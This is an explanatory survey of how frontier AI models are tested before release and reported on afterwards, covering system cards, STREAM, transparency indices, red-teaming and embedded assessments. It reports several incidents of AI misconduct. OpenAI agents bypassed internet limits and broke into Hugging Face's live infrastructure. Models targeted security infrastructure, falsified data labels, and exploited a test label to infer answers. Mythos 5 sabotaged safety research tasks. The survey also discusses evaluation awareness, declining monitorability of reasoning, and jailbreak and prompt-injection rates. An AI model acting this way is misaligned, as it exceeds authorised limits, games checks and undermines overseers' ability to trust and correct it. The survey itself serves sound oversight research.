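# Testing frontier AI models before release, reporting on them routinely, and combining the two

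## What is tested, what is reported and who does it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that build these models test them before release to learn whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it might itself act outside the limits its users set. They also publish reports on what they find. The procedures vary from automated tests that finish in days to investigations in which outsiders spend weeks in a company's offices. People who want AI companies held to account disagree about how experts should spend their limited time.

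Developers do most of the testing, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The British government tests models through its AI Security Institute (AISI). *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute posted before February 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, gives its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Secretary formed out of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, according to NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that bear on national security, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. In late September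 2026 a presidential order told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. CAISI has since taken the name in the NIST title and become CAISSI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent organisation, also tests frontier models and has twice sent staff to work inside a developer. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

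### From checkpoint to update

Training a model produces a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of its numerical parameters, and a developer can test any of them. Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4.6 lists "iterative model evaluations" as part of the release decision. At some point the developer starts using the model for its own work, often well before the public sees anything. This is called internal deployment. Release usually happens in stages and is followed by updates and new products built on the same model.

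OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through all of this in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed that, after internal evaluations, it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). "Critical" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company has promised extra safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security requirements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models also had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within what people have authorised, before staff could use them at all. Use was then restricted for a period before the models became more widely available inside the company as coding agents.

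OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the capability testing that went on in parallel. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of those flaws had been in the model's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. While working through that set, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attack chains against both. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra had crossed the threshold.

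Two days later the company published the system card, its public document on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and began the release. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By the end of September OpenAI had updated the card to correct Astra's results on a health benchmark that it had run with a wrong configuration, to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and to add material on two sibling models and a new line of always-on agents.

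All of this is OpenAI's own account. The August pause, the decision that restrained Astra most, was based on internal results that the public knew only in outline at the time. OpenAI published details of the cyber tests on September 1, more than three weeks later. It published the system card only on the day of release, so anyone who relies on the card alone learns about internal deployment after it has happened.

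Testing should also continue after release. The AI Security Institute would ideally test again whenever risk may have jumped: when a model in training outperforms the previous best, when a developer adds something like web search or a longer context window, and when outsiders discover a new way to get more out of an unchanged model.

### The model, the system and the company

A test result always belongs to some object, and much confusion comes from attaching it to another one.

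The narrowest object of testing is the model by itself. To find out what a model can do, testers have to get past its refusals, or they will measure those instead of its ability. Drawing out a model's full ability, through better prompts, added tools or further training, is called elicitation. This is why developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Customers use a larger system that combines the model with filters that screen requests, monitors that can halt a task, and rules about which accounts may do what. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) on the model alone, and notes that these tests cover only one layer of protection.

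Developers follow this division in their own procedures. They first assess capability and then, if a model crosses a threshold, assess whether the mitigations reduce the risk enough, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a description of practice by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

The broadest subject of testing is the company as a whole. In July 2026, during an internal cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents bypassed limits on their internet access and broke into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. In a later test built on the hardest tasks from that evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs when it had no production safeguards. But OpenAI believes, from retrospective testing, that the safeguards it had in production at the time would have prevented the break-in.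 If so, a test of the bare model would have revealed the danger and a test of the customer product would have found no problem. Neither test would have shown whether the company's practice was to apply those safeguards to its own experiments, which is what mattered here. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call it an abstraction error to examine one component in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole organisation.

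*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that a finding about one deployment should not carry over automatically to another workflow, customer base or jurisdiction, because the risk changes with the setting.

### Evaluation, report, verification, audit

People use these words loosely, but Brundage and colleagues define three of them most carefully. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. A verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of computing used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards. "Assessment" is their umbrella term. A report differs from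 these because it only tells other people what someone found.

A single test result can be involved in evaluation, reporting, verification and auditing. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Running those prompts was an evaluation, and OpenAI reported the result when it published the figure. An outside group would verify the figure if it ran the same prompts on the same model and got about the same result. An auditor would then ask whether 91.5% was good enough under the company's own framework, who decided that it was, and on what evidence.

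Readers can therefore conclude less from a published score than they might expect. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for putting scattered public test results into one format, deliberately leaves open whether a score is adequate for safety, since that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. The phrase "tested by a third party" is also ambiguous. The Frontier Model Forum uses it for three kinds of work: checking the developer's own tests, applying methods the outsiders choose themselves, and lending expertise and extra staff during a busy period. The last is useful but hardly a check on the developer. AISI wrote that the science was too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

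Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system's properties. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

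### The forms side by side

Automated benchmarks give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and software, often another language model following an expert's marking guide, grades the answers. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model or its safeguards fail. Experts at the AI Security Institute (AISI) either work through a defined scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with the model and without it, for instance with only an internet search. AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, but it also acknowledges that experts usually try each red-teaming scenario only once and that human trials are too slow to cover every danger. The table's durations for these three kinds of test come from AISI's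 post and may have changed since.

The system card has grown very long. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi put that model's card at 244 pages, and Anthropic now publishes a short summary table for each model alongside the card. A risk report appears periodically and covers a company's models and practices as a whole. The two overlap in practice. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on the company's Risk Reports and updates to them.

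The US government already tests AI models routinely. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* explains that EO 14409 separately asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them.

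Embedded assessment is the newest form. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as independent evaluation with employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. The paper counts two so far. In one, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In the other, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Most other outside testers have worked through an API, the interface software uses to send queries to a model.

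| Form | What it examines | Who does it | Access needed | Usual duration | What comes out in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | A model's score on fixed tasks | Developers, governments, outside groups | API | A few days; one to two weeks with checking and write-up | Scores, often inside a system card |
| Expert red-teaming | Abilities in open-ended use; strength of safeguards | Specialists, in-house or external | API, often with safeguards reduced | One to several weeks | A summary, without details that would help attackers |
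| Uplift trial | What people achieve with the model and without it | Researchers with recruited participants | A working model for the participants | Several weeks | A study or a summary of results |
| System card | The evidence behind one release | Developer | Full internal access | Appears at release; later amendments | The card itself |
| Risk report | Risks across a company's models and practices | Developer | Full internal access | Periodic | The report, or a public version of it |
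| Government test | Capabilities that bear on national security; safeguards | AISI, CAISI and other agencies | Model before or after release, often with safeguards reduced | Days to several weeks | Selected results, sometimes nothing |
| Embedded assessment | Live internal systems and working practices | Independent evaluators such as METR | Like an employee's | Six days and three weeks so far; advocates want it continuous | The evaluators' report |
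| Audit | Claims and practices against a stated standard | Qualified third party | Non-public records, systems and staff, depending on the level | Not settled; Illinois law requires one a year | A conclusion or summary; the full text may go only to the board or a regulator |

Across these forms, tests with more access also tend to last longer, but the amount published doesn't follow the same pattern. A government can test an unreleased model for weeks and publish nothing, while a developer publishes a book-length account of its own work.

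### Where the positions part

There are four views on which of these forms should have priority. Some people think publishing a report with every model does the most good, because it is easy to repeat and lets anyone compare companies. Others would prioritize intensive testing before each release, because a developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back at that point. A third group favors deep investigations that aren't tied to a release. They argue that much of the danger now arises inside the company, from models that customers may never use. A fourth group would run light checks on every model and reserve the more demanding work for those that set off a stated trigger, such as a test score or a jump in computing power.

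People who favor testing before release, routine reporting or a combination disagree about whether a test that uses few resources can show when a model needs a more intensive one, and about how much testers can learn from deeper access that ordinary tests and reports miss. They also disagree about whether those findings justify the staff time, computing, delay and exposure of secrets, and about who should decide what the public can read.

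## The case for a published report with every model

Publishing a report with each model is a practice older than today's chatbots. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers attach a short document, called a model card, to every trained model they release. The card would explain what the model was for, how its makers had tested it, and how well it worked for different groups of people, for example by age or skin type. The paper's two sample cards described a program that detects smiling faces and another that detects toxic comments.

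Four years later OpenAI released GPT-4 with a "system card", which covered more than earlier model cards, including the harm people might do with the product and the safeguards OpenAI had put around the model. Cards then grew quickly. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, has 6 pages of assessments, while its card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has more than 200, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026). The Mythos card covers the model's responses to an irritating, repetitive prompt and includes an analysis by a psychologist. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) puts that model's card, from November 2025, at 150 pages, and ypyl's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) puts its successor's, from three months later, at 212.

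Other companies publish less. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" next to Anthropic's "giant doorstops". Google DeepMind says Google keeps its cards short and puts the full results of its dangerous-capability tests in separate safety reports. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, and tests of whether the model could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation.

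### Inside a current card

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is a good example of what developers now put in these documents. Besides the jailbreak tests, it has an alignment section on Astra's own conduct. In a simulation OpenAI ran with more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also explains how its alignment tests relate to the model's training and how they are limited by evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better, so its good results are weaker evidence about ordinary use.

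As a precaution, OpenAI also says it monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. It has a similar arrangement inside the company. But it reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Developers look for misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less.

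Anthropic's system cards cover similar topics at greater length. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 starts with capabilities such as software engineering and financial analysis, then covers tests of safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, safety in agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps with tools) and alignment. The executive summary of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 opens with the most serious risks: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. Anthropic concludes overall in that card that Opus 4.8 does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model.

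### What supporters claim for the practice

Routine reports cover models that nobody would pick for a long investigation. In June 2026 Anthropic published a full card for Claude Sonnet 5, although it did not consider the model an advance on its most capable ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". An inquiry reserved for the most capable models would have missed that rise. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for an image generator and a set of audio models alongside the flagship, Gemini 4 Argon.

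Regular reports also let outsiders compare a model with its predecessors and rivals. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that governments need published test results to avoid both too much caution and too little. Published results also let people outside the company see a dangerous ability coming and prepare for it, and let other researchers criticise and improve the test methods. McCaslin and colleagues also cite companies in other industries that controlled the safety evidence. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

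Publication also exposes mistakes. In the first version of the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic stated that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. It had also trained on the public test set, as it acknowledges in the changelog of its *System Card* (2025). The reported scores came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on, so the error did not undo the result, but readers could now judge that for themselves. A one-word correction to the Opus 4.6 card matters more, because it affects which models a commitment covers. Anthropic had misquoted an earlier commitment as applying to "all future models" above a certain capability, when the original covered "all future frontier models", and it records the correction in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026).

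Finally, supporters say that reports take little enough work to repeat for every model. The developer has already run its tests, and when McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own reporting standard, many items took only a few sentences. The card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* also saves effort by referring readers to the previous model's card for its acceptable-use rules and more detail on known limitations. This argument is less convincing for a 200-page card. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) note in *AI Transparency Atlas* that thorough documentation takes dedicated teams for safety testing, data records and version management.

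### Whether readers can judge the tests

A published score helps only if readers can tell what it means. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, to make that possible. Its first version has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse. They refined the criteria with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

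| Category | What the developer has to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The danger and the ability that the test bears on; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question with an answer | A score means little to someone who can't tell what the test measures or how hard it is |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and who checked it. For human graders: who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. For an AI grader: which model it was, its instructions, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another model | Multiple choice is often easier than open answers, and AI graders can favour models from their own family |
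| Elicitation (3) | The exact version tested; the safeguards active at the time and any attempts to get past them; the prompts, tools and computing limits | A low score may come from refusals or from a weak effort by the testers |
| Performance (3) | Average or best scores; the uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions | One dangerous answer can matter more than a harmless average |
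| Baseline (5) | With a human comparison: who took part and how the testers recruited them; their scores and any differences in their version of the test; how the testers drew out their performance. Without one: the reason, and another point of comparison | Readers need to know whether 60% is the level of a student or an expert |
| Interpretation (5) | The overall conclusion and the evidence for it; what results would have overturned it, and whether the developer fixed these in advance; a forecast of near-term performance; the time available to interpret results before release; any notable disagreements | A developer can otherwise fit its conclusion to the scores afterwards |

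Meeting a criterion's minimum requirement earns half a point, and meeting its fuller requirement earns a whole point. To illustrate the criterion on which scores count as evidence, McCaslin and colleagues imagine a developer that tests a model's skill at laboratory troubleshooting. Before the test, the developer registers that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score 60% and the real work is harder than the multiple-choice questions. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger and would call for further tests.

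The information has to be in the model report itself, even if the benchmark's creators have published it elsewhere. STREAM does not grade the quality of the tests, so a developer could run a poor test and still get full marks if it described the test well enough for readers to see the flaws.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to three reports published in the spring of 2025, before the standard existed. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. For most of the tests, two analysts scored the reporting separately and settled their differences with a third, and the companies had a chance to object.

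Of the 23 criteria in the count, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, 8 of them fully, and 7 were met by none. Developers met far fewer criteria for any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for another test in the same report. The best-reported test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

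Some of the gaps could change a reader's conclusion. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and the new model looked somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version than the model had. Google's readers could see that the model had improved but couldn't tell that it had reached expert level.

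The o3 report could mislead readers in a different way. OpenAI gave the model the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work, in a version with one correct choice per question. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, where a model has to pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. Still, outsiders found the problem because OpenAI had named the test and the answer format.

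None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of the results that would have changed the developer's verdict about danger. The last omission seems the most serious. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* says an outsider should be able to trace the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations, and finally to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, readers see the company's judgement but can only partly trace how the company reached it.

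These results are from early 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Cards have become longer since then, but a longer card can still omit the results that would have changed its author's mind.

### Scoring the companies

If every developer publishes a report, outsiders can rank developers by how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing; 30 cover the model and its release, including risk tests; and 36 cover its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public material. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct and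 add to the record, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in between. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but Wan and colleagues had since introduced 55 new indicators, kept only 9 unchanged, and deliberately made several stricter. These changes probably explain some of the decline, but transparency also fell, because some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

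For safety, the details matter more than the total. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three gave evidence on whether their mitigations worked, and none adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because capability scores help to sell a model, while risk results can help someone to sue. A high total also doesn't mean that a company has handled dangerous models well. IBM, for example, put the entire cost of one of its Granite 3 models at about $10 million, far less than a frontier model costs.

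The index took a year to produce, but Mamirov and colleagues used an automated pipeline to score 50 models for less than $3 in total. They first looked at the model cards of five frontier models and 100 from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section titles. Information about a model's use appeared under 97 of them. Because the titles vary so much, the pipeline ignores the layout and searches the web for each item on a list. Three language models independently label what it finds as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the score, and critical risks, such as help with weapons, count for another 20%.

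On this measure xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reach about 80%, and most providers fall below 60%. So xAI is near the top of one ranking and tied for last in the other. The rankings differ partly because the projects count different things. The index covers licensed data, water use and customer statistics, and its xAI score is based on Grok 3. The atlas gives more weight to the topics that xAI's cards concentrate on, such as refusals and dual-use risks. There is also reason to doubt the graders. Wan and colleagues tried their own AI agent on the six companies that had not submitted reports. For each company, it found information that people had missed on 8 to 17 indicators, and missed information that people had found on 4 to 16. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and deciding which material counted often took an expert. Automation looks useful for locating disclosures, but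 a ranking built on it alone deserves little weight. Neither project tested whether what the companies disclosed was true.

### A close reading of one card

A reader with time and expertise can get more out of a card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card for these two Claude models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because they depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot get. It found the same practice across the industry. It also found that Anthropic gives more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' models and about contamination, where a model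 has seen test material during training.

Simula's sharper criticism is that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows. The card includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. Simula also lists weaker protection against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) and worse handling of self-harm. It complains that Anthropic reported such declines quietly, under a reassuring headline.

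That complaint is only partly fair. In the card's summary, Anthropic reports "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm and adds that changes to the instructions it gives the model in its own app had largely dealt with them. On attacks during agentic work, it calls the model "broadly comparable" to Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, with scores between the two on some tests. Those scores are also a decline from the better of the two models, which a careful reader would notice, but the wording would reassure someone reading quickly.

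Simula also objects to a background safeguard that reduces performance on advanced tasks without users' knowledge. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card* quoted the passage about it from the card. In it, Anthropic says that it limits the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier AI development and that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". The public learned from the card about a restriction that users would not have discovered through the product. Simula's analysis is probably the best argument for routine reports, because the researchers based their criticism on documents that anyone can download.

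### Late and missing cards

All of this depends on the report appearing in time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to publicly disclosing its models' capabilities and limitations. On April 2, 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through testing before its release and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later Google still had not published the card, which came out on April 16. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report only once per model family, after the series became generally available. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues examined came out on June 27.

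Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the April card meager. He also worried that, with one full report per model family, Google might stop publishing separate results for versions adapted to purposes such as coding, even though these can behave very differently from the original model. Meta's Llama 4 card, published that spring, was about as short. OpenAI decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

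Reporting has improved somewhat since. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published in November, contains more information than the earlier Gemini cards. Google also published a separate safety report, in which it explains how it chose its weapons scenarios and warns that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain. Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 4.7 together with the model on April 16, 2026, according to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. OpenAI did the same with Astra in September.

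A late model card does the most harm when a release is hard to reverse. McCaslin and colleagues make this point about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and keep. The GPT-4.1 case is more awkward for supporters than the late Gemini card because, except where the law now requires disclosure, developers decide which models are worth a report.

### Secrets, attackers and the incentive to test

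Developers have reasons to leave information out of their reports. Mamirov and colleagues note that detailed reports can expose training methods, data sources and design choices to competitors. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data. But they also found that IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its models, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and they conclude that the company's own choice explains much of the difference. IBM sells to businesses and may have less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI. The case for secrecy is much stronger for training data than for safety tests. Competitors learn little from the number of questions in a biology test or the qualifications of the people who graded it. Elicitation methods are an exception, since a good way to draw out a model's abilities can be commercially valuable.

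Elicitation details and the questions in a weapons test could also help attackers. STREAM lets a developer black out the dangerous parts of a sample question, so that readers see how long and technical a good answer has to be without learning which pathogen it concerns. A developer can also withhold a detail from the public without losing points if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. This seems reasonable, but the public has to trust the outside body, and the developer has to give that body enough access to support its statement.

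Some worry that publication discourages testing, because a company that has to publish whatever it finds has a reason to look less hard. Wan and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that a company could increase its liability by reporting risks, but their evidence is about companies that keep quiet and does not show that any of them cancelled a test. Astra illustrates why a company might be tempted to test less. OpenAI measured how well it could monitor the model's reasoning, found a decline and published it. Gonzales (2026) then built an article, *GPT-6 Astra*, around that disclosure to explain why the model was "so controversial". A competitor that had never made the measurement would have had nothing to disclose and would not have faced such an article.

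A reporting standard can reduce this advantage by making some omissions visible. Under STREAM, a developer that did not repeat a test under different conditions, or did not check its AI grader against people, gets at least partial credit for saying so and none if it says nothing. But the standard applies only to the tests that appear in a report, so a developer that never ran a biology test avoids a poor STREAM score.

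## The case for intensive testing before each release

A published report usually reaches outsiders on the day the model does. People who would put intensive testing first want the findings earlier, when the developer has more options. Before release, it can retrain the model, add filters, limit who gets it or withhold it. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and later fixes won't change those copies. A model that runs only on the developer's servers is easier to correct, because the developer can change its filters overnight. But someone who used it in the first week to find a flaw in a bank's software would still know about the flaw. Early testing therefore matters most for open-weight models and for abilities, such as hacking, that an attacker can use immediately.

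This argument took its present form in 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al.) asked developers to test whether a model has abilities that could cause extreme harm and whether it is inclined to use them, and to let the results guide decisions about training and release. OpenAI had already tried something similar before releasing GPT-4 that March. It gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The team tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and gather resources, and found it ineffective at this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that the team could not fine-tune the model and did not have access to the version that was released.

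### One test from start to finish

The biology tests of GPT-6 Astra are an example of how pre-release testing works today. The developer first chooses which checkpoint to share. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, a pre-release checkpoint, a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals on biology, and two configurations with safeguards. SecureBio needed more than one version to learn both what the model could do and what a customer could get out of it. OpenAI's production filters were off during the capability tests.

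The next step is to elicit the model's abilities. The AI Security Institute does this with better prompts, added tools, further training and different settings, such as how random the answers are. It practises on different tasks from the ones it scores, because otherwise this work would inflate the result. The right amount of effort depends on the attacker the testers have in mind. If that is a beginner, they should use the prompts a beginner would write. A well-funded group would get more out of the model, so testing for that threat takes more work.

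Whether a model scores above or below a threshold can depend on how evaluators count refusals, which few readers would think to ask about. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions, written with Gryphon Scientific, about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon. OpenAI compares the model's score with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, well below the baseline, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, and OpenAI used that figure as a cautious upper limit. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out of its calculation.

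Testers also have to read what the model did. In a test where Astra had to pick out proteins that bind to a target, OpenAI found that some interim checkpoints had worked out how many answers were correct. The test environment contained a label with the phrase "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test partly for this reason.

The testers then report to the developer, which repairs what it can and tests again. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds on Astra to check that old weaknesses had not returned, then attacked the model with its latest automated red-teaming programs. There is some evidence that this cycle works. AISI's red-teamers had once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, but by December 2025 they needed several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Several hours is not long for a determined attacker, though,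 and the red-teamers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers also had their own reasons to improve their safeguards, so the improvement can't all be credited to AISI.

### What the different tests measure

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do without restrictions. Whether Astra was more dangerous in biology than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended on which ability SecureBio tested. When asked to rebuild biological AI models from the papers that described them, the helpful-only version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks. On a test about human pathogens, however, Astra's pre-release checkpoint scored 65.9% and Sol scored 66.5%.

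Expert red-teaming can also measure ability, but the expert decides what to try next after seeing what the model has just done. This makes it good at finding things that nobody wrote a question for, but two teams can reach different answers. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber abilities Critical after its own investigation, in which Astra broke through a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, an outside security firm, also found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that these abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

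OpenAI defines its Critical threshold by what a model can do to hardened targets, so someone who had only Irregular's results might have placed Astra below that threshold. The two teams may have defined "hardened" differently. Even if they used the same definition, OpenAI was right to give more weight to its own result, because one working attack proves the ability exists, while a failed attempt may only mean the testers didn't find the right approach.

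Safeguard tests show whether a model's protections hold. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacks on AI systems, tried 1,810 prompt injections on a version of Astra with its safeguards on. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure is useful to a customer who lets the model read email, but it doesn't measure what someone could do with the model if they obtained it without the safeguards.

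Alignment assessments test what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm, such as whether it deceives users or exceeds its instructions. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, put a near-final version of Astra through six simulated environments. In one of them, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates as substantial evidence in either direction, because Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days for the work.

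### What outsiders can add

Developers can run all four kinds of test themselves, but the Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons to bring in outside testers, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

An outsider can confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests, which is most useful when a score is surprising or falls just short of a threshold. The outsider needs nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the marking rules, and the Forum admits that these are often hard to get. An outsider can also review the method without running anything, for instance by asking whether a hacking exercise tests the skills of an attacker or only skill at puzzles. Or a reviewer can follow the developer's whole argument from the test results to the decision to release, and might notice that the developer has treated a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety.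 But someone who only reads documents about how a safeguard is meant to work can miss how it fails in practice.

Outsiders can make testing more robust by using their own methods. If they are looking for dangerous abilities, a version of the model with little safety training helps. If they are attacking the safeguards, they need a version with the protections that customers will face. Outsiders can also supplement the developer's work with knowledge or staff that the developer lacks. Dyno Therapeutics, for example, developed one of the tests OpenAI used to judge whether Astra could help experts design new biological threats.

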